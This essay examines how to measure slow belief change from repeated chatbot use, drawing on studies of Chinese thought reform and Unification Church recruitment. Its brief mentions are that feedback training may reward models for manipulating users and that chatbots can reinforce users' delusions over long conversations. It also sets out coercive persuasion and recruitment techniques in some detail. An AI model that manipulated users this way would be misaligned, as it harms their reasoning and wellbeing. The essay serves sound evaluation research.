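# Measuring gradual manipulation by AI in the light of research on cults and brainwashing

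## Why influence over many conversations is hard to test

Long-horizon influence is a change in what someone believes or does that builds up over many conversations with an AI chatbot. Much of it is harmless, as when a person who asks a chatbot about cooking every evening for a year ends up with different opinions about food. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning. Researchers have good methods for measuring how one conversation changes a belief, but poor methods for measuring the effect of two hundred. Psychiatrists, psychologists and sociologists have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, first with prisoners in Chinese re-education programmes and later with members of the groups popularly called cults. Their work is relevant to designing a test of slow belief change.

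### Chatbots, sessions and memory

Current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. When the user sends a message, the model receives it together with the conversation so far and generates a reply. A message and its reply make up a turn. A session is one continuous conversation of any length.

A model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so companies build memory around it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that a new chat can draw on past chats, saved details about the user, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each reply and keeps updating a summary of the user's circumstances, but it does not keep everything. Users can switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to it. By a user's fortieth session, the chatbot may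 start with information about their divorce, job and grievances, and a test of its influence that starts from an empty account does not reproduce those conditions.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators can test most abilities using only the model, for example by giving it programming problems and counting the correct answers. Influence is harder to test because it also depends on how a person responds. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) pointed out that the effect depends on who the user is and where the system is deployed, and that it accumulates with repeated exposure. Yet the most common evaluations are still automated. Some check whether a model refuses when asked to influence someone, and others have it converse with a program that simulates a user.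 Evaluators can rerun such tests regularly at little cost, but the results describe only the model's behaviour.

### The usual persuasion test

Studies that test a model's persuasiveness on people nearly always follow the same procedure. A participant rates their agreement with a statement, for instance that the government should build more nuclear power stations, from 0 to 100. They then read one persuasive message, or have one chat with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and rate the statement again immediately afterwards. A control group gives ratings without the persuasion, so that the researchers can allow for second thoughts and the effect of answering the same question twice. The difference that remains is the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

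Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest version of this test so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Chats could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Across the conditions they tested, opinion moved by 9.4 points on average. Because people were assigned to the persuasive chat at random, the chat must have caused the shift, which no study of chat logs alone can establish. A conversation with GPT-4o also persuaded people 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent.

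Many studies before 2025 involved no conversation. Bai and colleagues (2023) compared arguments by the early model GPT-3 with human ones on issues such as smoking bans, and Goldstein and colleagues (2024) did much the same with propaganda. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, the AI company Anthropic (2024) had people rate a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rate the claim again. Most of them moved by one point or not at all. The researchers stated that they studied only single messages and did not measure longer-term effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 720 such messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared models with human persuaders,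 and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single static message.

Persuasion studies are moving beyond single messages, but they are still usually confined to a single session. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) takes one rating before and one after, on the same scale. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative chats with 1,035 people. Its measurement was careful, with distractor questions and several different ratings, but all of it came immediately after the chat, and the paper leaves open whether the shifts last for hours, days or weeks. *MERIT* (2026), a paper on software for persuasive dialogue, describes that field too as largely confined to single sessions.

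In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that social psychologists have narrowed the idea of persuasion to a short-term change of attitude between two surveys. Communication scholars use the word for a process that unfolds over time, and they include changes in behaviour and in where people go for information. If someone leaves a chat with the same opinion but now takes every question to the chatbot, a second rating of that opinion would not detect the change.

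### Half a point per conversation

Suppose a woman rates her belief that her colleagues are working against her at 20 out of 100. She talks to a chatbot about work five evenings a week, and each conversation leaves her half a point more convinced. A researcher who tests her before and after one of these conversations would, at best, measure a change from 20 to 20.5. Hardly anyone can rate their own beliefs that finely, and many scales don't allow it. Each step on a scale from 1 to 7 covers about a sixth of the range. The slider in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) moved only in steps of 20 points, which the researchers chose to force a definite stance. Averaging over a very large sample could reveal the half-point change, but most readers would call it negligible.

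After six months she has had 130 conversations. If every half-point shift has lasted, she has moved 65 points, to 85.

That sum assumes that nothing fades, and some of it surely does. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in their 2025 experiments a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. In the invented case, if each half point shrinks to 40 percent of its size every month, losses soon catch up with gains, and she levels off at 32, about 12 points above where she started. But if the part that survives the first month is permanent, each conversation leaves at least a fifth of a point behind, and after half a year she has moved by 26 points or more. The steps could also grow, if a chatbot with memory builds on what she accepted last week. A test of one conversation would find the same half point in all of these cases. Even a follow-up after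 a month would show only how well the effect of one conversation lasts, not what a second conversation would add.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites recent findings that AI-generated content tends to sway people more after longer and more personal contact with the system. It also gives two reasons why influence may be weaker in ordinary life. People meet competing views there, as the woman in the example presumably does when a friend tells her that her colleagues are fine, and being wrongly persuaded has worse consequences than it does in a survey.

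To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs her belief trajectory, meaning her degree of belief measured repeatedly over turns, sessions or weeks. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) makes the case for this within a single dialogue. Ratings before and after show that a belief moved but not when, so a model that persuades steadily can look the same as one that owes its score to a few lucky exchanges. The paper therefore proposes asking at every turn. The same reasoning applies between sessions, where data are much scarcer. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) assembled one of the few datasets in *Talk2AI*. Italian adults talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, ten turns each time, and reported after every session how far their opinion had changed. That is still only forty turns in a month. Of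 the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 passed the quality checks. Losing so many participants is a problem because those who stay may be the ones who liked the chatbot most.

### End points and trajectories

Psychiatrists have made the general complaint most fully in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*. The article begins with a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Other users sleep badly, withdraw from people and narrow their attention to the chatbot, sometimes without the model ever producing an overtly unsafe sentence. The article argues that such cases often have no single tipping point and that the risk accumulates over the dialogue, as each validation of a doubtful idea makes the next one easier.

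Most safety tests score an end point, the model's last reply in a short scripted exchange. Test designers usually fix the number of turns in advance, and newer multi-turn methods tend to use five. That number is sensible because relationship talk and displays of empathy usually first appear after the second turn, and human annotators can still label a five-turn conversation reliably. But harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges, so a model can pass the test and still contribute to the harm. Morrin and colleagues compare this kind of testing to an alcohol programme that takes only patients who are already visibly jaundiced.

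Long conversations also change how the model behaves. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in them, and in October 2025 it published a 40-turn evaluation on suicide and self-harm. Replies from the August version of GPT-5 got worse as conversations got longer, while those from the October version stayed more consistent. A score taken at turn five would therefore have overstated how well the August version behaved later in the conversation. The result also shows that a developer who measures the decline can reduce it.

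The article recommends that evaluators score the whole dialogue. They should report how certainty shifts from turn to turn and whether the chatbot repairs a contradiction when someone challenges it, and they should calibrate short tests against long, realistic conversations. The article adds that transcripts will never be enough, because two users can write much the same words while one is calm and the other highly agitated. Someone also has to ask users how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against the idea, how strong their urge to keep talking is, and how they slept that night.

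This argument rests on published cases and clinical reports. It doesn't estimate how common such drift is or how often the crisis would have happened without the chatbot, and the paper calls for research to move "from anecdotes to denominators". It focuses on psychosis and suicide, and a slow change in someone's politics or religion may develop differently. But the mismatch between five turns and several hundred remains regardless of these unknowns, and a month-long trial that Gausen described shows what a short test can miss. Among 3,500 people who talked to models with varying tendencies to seek a relationship with the user, the desire for AI companionship rose over the weeks while enjoyment of it fell. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A questionnaire after the first session would have recorded only the better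 mood.

### What research on cults can offer

Research on cults is one of the few fields that have studied how convictions change through months or years of sustained contact, and it is a large one. In everyday speech, a cult is a group with unusual, often extreme beliefs and an intense devotion to a leader or a cause. Most scholars avoid the word because its definitions diverge and because it is usually an insult. Someone who calls a group a cult has already judged it, and has partly implied that its members did not join for reasons of their own, which is what a researcher would want to find out. The neutral term is new religious movement, which means a religious or spiritual group of modern origin at the margin of its society's dominant religious culture. This term is also imprecise, since scholars disagree about how recent a movement must be to count as new. They estimate that there are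 tens of thousands of such movements, most of them with only a few members.

Researchers who study these movements have long faced problems that now face anyone who tests chatbots. They need to know about the people who drifted away as well as those who stayed, and they have to separate the group's influence from changes the person was already looking for. They have also argued for decades over brainwashing, the claim that groups can use systematic methods to change people's convictions or trap people in them, largely independently of those people's own reasons.

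A chatbot differs from a new religious movement in three ways. A movement is a group whose members befriend newcomers and show approval or disappointment, whereas a chatbot user is typically alone with one program. Some of the people studied in this literature, especially the prisoners in China, were confined, while a chatbot user can close the window. Finally, a movement often has a leader who may want belief, labour or money from followers, but a chatbot can push someone towards a false belief without anybody having planned it. This last difference is the least clear-cut because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations.

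## Thought reform in Chinese prisons and prison camps

After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communists set out to change the political convictions of their own population. In the early 1950s they used similar methods on several thousand United Nations soldiers captured in the Korean War and on Western civilians arrested in China. Their name for the programme translates as "ideological remoulding" or thought reform. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton divided it into confession, in which people had to expose and renounce the wrongs of their past, and re-education, which they had to undergo until they saw the world as Communists did.

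### The word "brainwashing"

Edward Hunter, an American journalist, introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 as a translation of *hsi nao*, literally "wash brain", which he had heard from Chinese informants. He was also a CIA employee, as Kent and Lindquist note in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2019). His book *Brainwashing in Red China* came out in 1951, during the Korean War. American prisoners in that war signed peace petitions, praised the Chinese on the radio and in some cases confessed to germ warfare, and brainwashing seemed to explain their behavior.

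The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* attributed the results of brainwashing to police methods developed by trial and error, and found no drugs, hypnosis or new psychological principles. Many people, by contrast, thought brainwashing was a secret and irresistible technique, perhaps derived from Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments on dogs.

The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing* (1960), traced the Chinese methods to the Communist Party's years as a guerrilla movement. The Party was then short of soldiers and depended on peasants for food, so it had to win over neutral people and captured enemies. The Chinese put a prisoner in a cell with others who were further along in their reform, whereas Soviet interrogators isolated their prisoners.

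### Lifton's interviews

Lifton worked in Hong Kong for seventeen months in 1954 and 1955. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had been through thought reform in prison and 15 Chinese who had mostly been through it in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Seven of the Westerners were German, seven were French and five were American, though later accounts sometimes call all 25 Americans. Thirteen of the 25 were missionaries.

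He usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner, often beginning within days of their release. He interviewed fifteen Chinese, eleven of them through an interpreter, and continued with some for more than a year. The early start mattered because when he visited many of the Westerners again three or four years later, he found that they had begun to reconstruct the experience in memory.

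The study had no comparison group, and nobody had measured these people's beliefs before their arrest. Lifton could also interview only people he could reach, and most of the Chinese among them had left the mainland, often because they had reacted badly to thought reform. Two Westerners who seemed converted when they crossed the border refused to discuss their experiences with him. His interviews can therefore show in detail how the pressure worked on particular people, but not how often it succeeded.

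### From arrest to confession

Lifton combined the Westerners' accounts into a sequence of twelve steps. One of his main cases was a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent, who had practised in China for twenty years before spending three and a half years in prison. His captors began by attacking his identity, telling him that he was not really a doctor and that medicine was a cover for spying. They put him in chains, and his cellmates held "struggles", sessions in which the whole group denounced him. Everyone around him treated his guilt as obvious, and he began to feel that he deserved punishment, although he did not yet know what for. He also had to denounce friends and colleagues, which turned him against his former life.

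Some prisoners broke down at this point, thinking of suicide or hearing voices. Then the officials became kind. One priest remembered that on Christmas Day the judge received him in a sunlit room, offered him tea and cigarettes, and asked him to make his confession "really good". The demand had not changed, but the prisoner could now see how to meet it, and Lifton thought that relief made him a willing partner in his own reform.

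The confessions also changed over time. Prisoners typically began with wild inventions, which the officials rejected, and then confessed everything they could think of. Eventually they learned to describe real events from "the people's standpoint", so a casual remark about approaching armies became passing on military intelligence. In the study sessions, instructors used the prisoners' own ideals against them. One asked a priest, who had a servant at the mission, whether he believed in serving others, and then asked who had made his bed there.

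As prisoners made progress, they gained better conditions, frank conversations and the company of people who accepted them. Vincent became a doctor again, but was now sympathetic to Communism. After his release, he trusted neither side and for a time missed the order of prison life.

Lifton interpreted all this as a symbolic death and rebirth. He was strongly influenced by psychoanalysis, and another observer might have divided the same stories into different steps. He also noted that nobody responded completely to every step.

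### Eight criteria of a totalist setting

Lifton then proposed eight criteria for recognising ideological totalism, his term for any setting that demands total belief. The examples here come from the prisons and from the study groups outside them.

- Milieu control: the group controls what people can read, hear and say, and in the end what they allow themselves to think. Prisoners received no letters and no non-Communist newspapers.
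- Mystical manipulation: leaders arrange experiences that appear spontaneous and seem to confirm a higher purpose. Vincent thought he had hit on a clever new way of confessing, and realised only later that the officials had left him no other.
- Demand for purity: the group divides the world into pure and impure and expects constant striving for perfection, which keeps people feeling guilty. Cellmates treated taking up too much room while asleep as a sign of bourgeois selfishness.
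- Cult of confession: people must reveal their faults and private thoughts, which the group then uses. Members of study groups wrote autobiographies, and the others searched them for reactionary tendencies.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is the final truth, and nobody may question it. Prisoners had to accept that the government was infallible, so its accusations had to be correct.
- Loading the language: ordinary words take on special meanings, and stock phrases, which Lifton called thought-terminating clichés, close off discussion. Cellmates who put relentless pressure on a man to confess were "helping" him.
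- Doctrine over person: when someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way. A prisoner who had written home about a trip through farmland had to remember the letter as economic intelligence for the enemy.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist, usually in the sense that outsiders and doubters count for nothing. One inspector told a prisoner that reform was the road to life and that the only other road led to death.

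The eight criteria describe a setting but not its effect on people, so a group could meet all of them and convince hardly anybody. Lifton generalised them from cases and did not measure whether groups that meet more of them change their members more. Other people later applied them to religious movements that confined nobody, and they are an obvious starting point for labelling chat transcripts. In his 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that cult leaders were studying the chapter too, apparently to distance their groups from the patterns in it. Anyone who publishes a checklist for manipulation should expect some readers to use it the same way.

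### Schein's three stages

Schein interviewed returning prisoners of war for the US Army in 1953. For *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961), he and his colleagues interviewed fifteen civilians, three to five years after their experience of thought reform. They looked for people who had felt its full force, whether or not it had worked, so the sample is not representative. Schein used "coercive persuasion" to mean persuading people who are prevented from leaving. He described the process in three stages, usually called unfreezing, changing and refreezing.

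Unfreezing weakens what holds a person's beliefs in place. In the prisons this meant poor food, broken sleep, manacles, no contact with home, and cellmates who would treat the prisoner only as a criminal. A man with his hands chained behind his back depended on these cellmates to feed him. The pressure could last day and night for months, and Schein thought the lack of private time made it especially strong. This stage requires control over most of a person's surroundings.

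In Schein's account, a prisoner's change depended on his cellmates. It began when he noticed that they were sincerely trying to reform themselves. He felt guilty for having hated them and tried to understand how they saw him. A cell with several people was more likely to contain one who resembled him, and its members could tell him at once whether he was on the right track. They also agreed with one another, and a view is hard to dismiss when three or more people seem to have reached it independently.

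In the refreezing stage, the new beliefs become established. They last if they fit the person's other values and if the people around them agree. The prison could provide that agreement only until the prisoner left. A Canadian teacher whom Lifton calls Jane Darrow came out after more than four years praising her captors. At home she talked for hours with an older friend, who encouraged her doubts by listening without judging and occasionally pointing out Communist abuses. She also saw another former prisoner who had kept his new convictions more completely, and being with him made her feel guilty about her doubts. Three months after her release, she expected to become a left-wing liberal again.

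### What happened to the prisoners

The soldiers in Korea went through a cruder programme than the civilians. More than 40 percent died in the first six months of captivity, mainly from hunger, cold and untreated illness. In the permanent camps the Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited informers and held back most letters, until the prisoners no longer trusted one another. They gave daily lectures, some of them badly informed. One speaker told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. The Chinese rewarded cooperation with fresh fruit, cigarettes and freedom of movement.

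The Chinese often began by seeking small admissions. According to an account on Global Dashboard, a prisoner might first admit that America had faults, then write out and sign a list of them, and later read the list to a discussion group or on the radio. The account quotes Schein, who observed that most men collaborated at some time in ways which "seemed to them trivial".

Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated ranged from 10 to 70 percent, depending on the definition of collaboration. Schein considered such figures meaningless because the men themselves often could not tell what would count as collaboration. Twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home when the war ended, but this is an uncertain measure of conversion, since a man who had informed on others had reason to fear returning whatever he thought of Communism. Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among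 the prisoners of war as a whole.

He estimated that perhaps no more than 50 of the Western civilians went through the full process. In the other cases, the prison was inefficient or the authorities did not think the prisoner important enough to reform. Lifton described 15 of his 25 Westerners as obviously confused when they came out and eight as apparent resisters, which leaves two apparent converts. Neither man's work gives a reliable percentage of prisoners who kept their new beliefs. Schein reported only that, of the Americans who had come out under Communist influence, several later wondered how they could have believed what they did, several wavered, and several still thought themselves guilty and held to the ethical principles they had learned.

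Schein judged the programme a relative failure "considering the effort devoted to it" in *Brainwashing and Totalitarianization in Modern Society* (Schein, 1959), according to a passage by Anthony and Robbins reproduced in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*. A year later he wrote that it remained a question whether a handful of converts and some propaganda, obtained with so much effort, made brainwashing a dangerous weapon. Both judgements weigh results against effort. Thought reform could occupy a cell full of people for years to convert one prisoner, whereas a company can run another chatbot conversation for very little money. A success rate too low to justify the effort of the Chinese programme could still matter in a product with a billion users.

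### Compliance and belief

Schein could reach this verdict because he distinguished compliance, which is doing or saying what someone demands, from belief, which is being convinced. Schein and colleagues wrote that social control in the camps was effective but indoctrination was not. A man who signed a peace petition for extra food had complied, but if his captors had used the signature as their measure, they would have counted him as a convert.

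Pretence and belief were harder to separate among the civilians. Darrow began by putting on what she called "a good show of being honest", and found it painful to keep up. She came to despise herself for pretending, and gradually she believed much of what she had been saying. But she never fully accepted that she had been a spy, the one point she clearly knew about first-hand. Before she spoke to reporters in Hong Kong, she asked herself how much her captors would want her to say. Nobody was directly coercing her when she made her statements on the day of her release, but they still did not simply report what she thought.

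People who resisted can mislead in the same way. A Belgian bishop told Lifton that he had won, but he had written such a forceful summary of the Communist case against missionaries that Lifton suspected the case still troubled him. The bishop also said he had been "almost converted" early on. On a single rating scale, he would have appeared unmoved.

In a footnote to his 1959 article, Schein wrote that where the authorities routinely enforce public agreement, it is hard to tell whether indoctrination has any lasting effect on private belief. Nobody can interpret the sentence "I believe in communism" without knowing what function the belief serves for the person who says it. Researchers studying belief therefore need to question people away from whoever is influencing them, and to look at what people do as well as what they say.

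### What depended on confinement

Some of the pressure depended on imprisonment, which let captors starve a prisoner, keep him awake, threaten to kill him, and cut off every other source of news and affection. Other parts of the process can happen to people who are not confined. They can make small commitments that lead to larger ones, reveal private faults to someone who later uses them, reinterpret their past in a new vocabulary, or want the approval of someone who has just criticized them. Lifton remarked that teachers and psychiatrists had begun to ask whether they were doing some of this themselves, and he thought their misgivings sometimes had a basis.

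The prison studies cannot show how much these methods of persuasion achieve on their own. The prisoners were hungry, frightened and without other company when the methods were used on them, and no study included a comparison group of similar people who heard the same arguments but were free to leave.

Thought reform outside the prisons comes closest to such a comparison, although the state could still punish anyone who refused. Study groups of ten to twelve people met in villages, schools and factories across China. Visitors were struck by how alike everyone looked, spoke and acted. But when Mao invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, people voiced a great deal of it, and defectors reported that people had taken part in the sessions only superficially. Schein also saw a strong effect on serious young people who wanted to build a new China. He concluded that the results were uneven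 and depended partly on the organisers' skill. Almost all the successful conversions of Western prisoners came from one prison in Peking, where the staff were more motivated and more capable than elsewhere.

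## How people join and leave new religious movements

Unlike prisoners in China, people who attended meetings of new religious movements in California or London in the 1960s and 1970s could usually leave, and most did. Sociologists could therefore observe persuasion without physical restraint or hunger, and some counted the people who left as well as those who stayed.

Much of this research concerns the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Its members regarded Moon as the Messiah, and outsiders called them Moonies. In the 1970s they worked long hours selling flowers and handing out tracts in the street, and were prepared to marry people they had never met. The press and the public commonly attributed this to brainwashing.

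### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied the movement's first American converts, under invented names. From early 1962 to mid-1963 they observed a small group on the West Coast around a Korean missionary they call Miss Lee. They also interviewed relatives, workmates and people who had shown some interest without joining. By the end of that period the group had 21 converts, and the researchers had full information on 15 of them. They concluded that a person became fully committed only under seven conditions:

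1. The person feels a strong and lasting tension between the life they have and the life they want.
2. They look for religious solutions to problems, and not psychiatric or political ones.
3. They have given up on conventional churches and see themselves as religious seekers.
4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town or a failure at college.
5. They have or form an emotional bond with a member.
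6. They have no close ties outside the group, or none that hold them back.
7. They spend time with committed members every day.

Lofland and Stark compared the sequence to a funnel because each condition left fewer possible recruits. Someone who met the first six conditions professed belief, and members accepted this as sincere. Only the seventh produced a "total convert", who gave the group their time and money. For many months, Miss Lee's early followers believed her, at least by their own account, but did little about it, unlike Schein's prisoners, who had often acted without believing. The followers gradually gave the group everything they had after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two others.

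Most of the first converts were already friends. Miss Lee won over a housewife, Bertha, and then two of Bertha's neighbours, the husband of one neighbour, and the husband's workmate. People also became fond of members before they accepted the doctrine. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Lester, a graduate student, had already turned his life over to Miss Lee when he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect.

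Ties to outsiders could keep people from joining. A newly married student had nearly joined, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He did not stop believing entirely until months later.

All the converts fitted the model, but this is weak support because Lofland and Stark had derived its seven conditions from the same people. They also acknowledged that many Americans live with worse tensions and never join anything.

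### Friends, and a rewritten past

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on another movement, the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist group. Its members chanted to a sacred scroll in their own homes and did not live communally. Snow took part for a year and a half, and the two researchers coded a random sample of testimonies from the movement's newspaper. In the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 58 percent of converts had joined through friends and 24 percent through relatives. Only 22 percent had been looking for religious solutions beforehand.

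The converts did report tension, with about three personal problems each. But the study had no control group, and such problems were common among other Americans. In a 1957 survey of adults, roughly 41 percent reported marital problems and 75 percent had had difficulty raising their children. Some converts said they had noticed their problems only after joining. One man remembered thinking he was "pretty cool", then discovering through chanting that he had been "a total loser". Snow and Phillips argued that conversion changes how people describe their past, so it may produce the remembered unhappiness that seems to explain it. They had the same doubt about turning points, which members often placed well after they had joined.

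Weak outside ties also turned out to be unnecessary for conversion. Nichiren Shoshu encouraged members to stay close to family and colleagues, who were all potential recruits. Snow and Phillips suggested that isolation matters more where a group lives communally or has a bad reputation. They kept two conditions, the emotional bond and frequent contact with members, and thought conversion to any group highly improbable without them.

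That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their numbers. We cannot tell how likely a member's friend is to join from the fact that 82 percent of converts came through friends or relatives, because the newspaper leaves out the friends who refused. Lofland and Stark's observations are better evidence on this point, since they watched affection come before belief as it happened. They also saw a close tie to an outsider keep someone from joining.

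### From the first dinner to full membership

*Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (Lofland, 1977) describes how the same movement recruited people a decade after the first study, when it had become much more organised. Recruitment had five stages. In *picking up*, a member started talking to a stranger in a public place and invited them to a dinner or a lecture. In *hooking*, friendly hosts at the dinner paid the guest close attention and proposed a weekend away. In *encapsulating*, members filled that weekend with talks, games and company, so the guest had little time alone and heard few other opinions. In *loving*, members showed the guest constant affection and approval. In *committing*, the guest stayed for longer and longer periods and began to do the movement's work.

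Chris Edwards, whose memoir The New York Review of Books discussed, went through much of this at the movement's camp at Boonville in California. A student of Kant and Hegel, he remembered feeling "high from this smiling group". He could send home only cards decorated with clowns and puppy dogs, and a member listened in when he telephoned. By the fourth week he was teaching newcomers himself, and barely six weeks after his first dinner he was a full-time member. This is one person's account, so it is not evidence of how often recruits moved through the stages this quickly.

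In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity to look for brainwashing. She did not find the techniques she had expected, but the members' subtle ways of drawing her in still influenced her, and she thought them powerful.

Lofland's stages concern what recruiters do, whereas most of his earlier conditions concern the recruit. But he still saw recruits as active in their own conversion. *Conversion*, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, quotes his advice to study "how people go about converting themselves". Many later researchers followed it and found recruits who compared alternatives and negotiated what they would have to do and believe. A guest can be evaluating a group while its members work hard to influence the decision.

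### Barker's study of the London workshops

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, made the most thorough count of who joined. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls a young member with a Cambridge history degree complaining that another sociologist had relied on a disaffected former member and the media. When she replied that the movement did not let scholars in, he asked whether she would study it if it did.

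She took about two years to secure the terms she wanted, including independent funding and a complete list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. According to Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, her surveys in 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

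Her critics called her an apologist for the movement, and some scholars objected when she and others attended conferences it sponsored. Her use of random sampling and outside funding answers part of that criticism. She also noticed that her presence affected members, because they could discuss doubts with her that they could not raise with outsiders, whom they saw as satanic, or with fellow members, who might report them. Anyone who repeatedly asks people about their beliefs may have a similar effect.

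Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Other writers have taken different figures from her books, often without making clear that the figures refer to different groups of people. They include a reviewer in The Spectator (1984) and two sources that *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* reproduces: the economist Laurence Iannaccone, and Bob and Gretchen Passantino, who cite Barker's 1989 book *New Religious Movements*.

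| Starting group | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in 1979 | 90% did not join; most joiners left within two years | Barker |
| 1,000 people whom members persuaded to attend an overnight programme in 1979 | 90% had no further involvement; 8% joined for more than a week; under 4% were members in 1981 | The Passantinos, in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* |
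| People who volunteered for a two-day workshop | 10% joined for more than a week; 4% were full-time members two years later | The Spectator |
| People who attended a two-day retreat | Fewer than 25% joined for more than a week; 5% were full-time members a year later | Iannaccone, in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* |
| Everyone who visited a centre | Fewer than 1 in 200 were in the movement two years later | Iannaccone, in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* |
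| Everyone who visited a centre in 1979 | At most 1 in 1,000 were members by the mid-1980s | Barker's 1989 book, in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. Iannaccone's "fewer than 25%" is consistent with 8 or 10 percent, though it suggests a higher figure. Five percent after one year is compatible with under 4 percent after two, because people kept leaving. The figures for visitors to a centre are far lower because most of those visitors never attended a workshop. Of the people who joined for more than a week, nearly half may still have been members in 1981.

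The same recruitment effort had a failure rate of about 50, 90 or 99.9 percent, depending on where the count began and ended. Anyone who reports what share of chatbot users came to hold a false belief will also have to choose whom to count, such as everyone with an account or only those who talked to the chatbot daily for a month.

High turnover also explains an argument Barker had with FAIR, a British anti-cult group. When she gave a low figure for British membership on the radio, FAIR's chairman protested that he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, since hundreds can pass through a movement that stays small. Other movements lost people at a similar pace. Hare Krishna, like the Unification Church, had no more than two or three thousand members in the United States, according to a legal brief that *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* describes. Barker later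 found that even among children born into the Unification Church, a large majority of the first group had left.

### Galanter's studies

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States at about the time of Barker's study. Barker described his results as remarkably similar to hers, although the American workshops had a reputation for being more intense. She reported that a member in Liverpool once told her she had a beautiful nose, while in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

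Galanter also surveyed people who had stayed. In Galanter and colleagues (1979), *The "Moonies"*, a representative sample of 237 members answered a 216-item questionnaire. They scored lower on general well-being than people of the same age and sex, and reported having had much more neurotic distress before their conversion than after it.

The movement may have made these people feel better, but they were describing their earlier distress from memory, as converts, and Snow and Phillips had found that converts learn to describe their old lives as worse. The sample also left out everyone who had joined, felt no better and left. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would have to question people before their first workshop and keep questioning those who left.

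### What a low conversion rate rules out

Barker (1986) argued in *Religious Movements* that the London figures showed mind control could hardly explain membership adequately. Her 2011 article concludes only that the movement's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. The figures clearly support this more limited conclusion, since nine in ten people went home without joining and most converts left within two years. The finding mattered in practice because people were telling anxious parents the opposite and recommending that they have their adult children kidnapped.

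Many causes affect only a few of the people exposed to them. Smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, yet most smokers never get it. A workshop could likewise impair the judgement of only one guest in twenty. One can therefore conclude that there was no mind control at all only by assuming that a real technique would work on most people.

The argument also assumes that everyone who agreed to attend received the full treatment. If Lofland's stages are right, much of the pressure came after the first weekend, so people who left on Sunday evening had experienced only part of it. But counting only those who stayed for weeks would not help. They stayed partly because they liked what they heard, so many of them would have joined even if the later stages had no effect.

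Membership is also an imperfect measure of belief. When he left, the student who chose his wife over Miss Lee's group still thought the message was probably true, but he would have counted as a failed recruitment.

The most serious gap is that a conversion rate, high or low, does not show how much difference the workshop made. Suppose that 1,000 people attend a workshop and 80 of them join, while 92 percent do not. Suppose also that a researcher had picked another 1,000 applicants at random and turned them away, but some joined anyway, through friends or a local centre. If 80 of those turned away joined, the workshop made no difference. If only 8 did, the workshop made joining ten times as likely and was responsible for 72 of its 80 converts. If 120 did, the workshop made people less likely to join.

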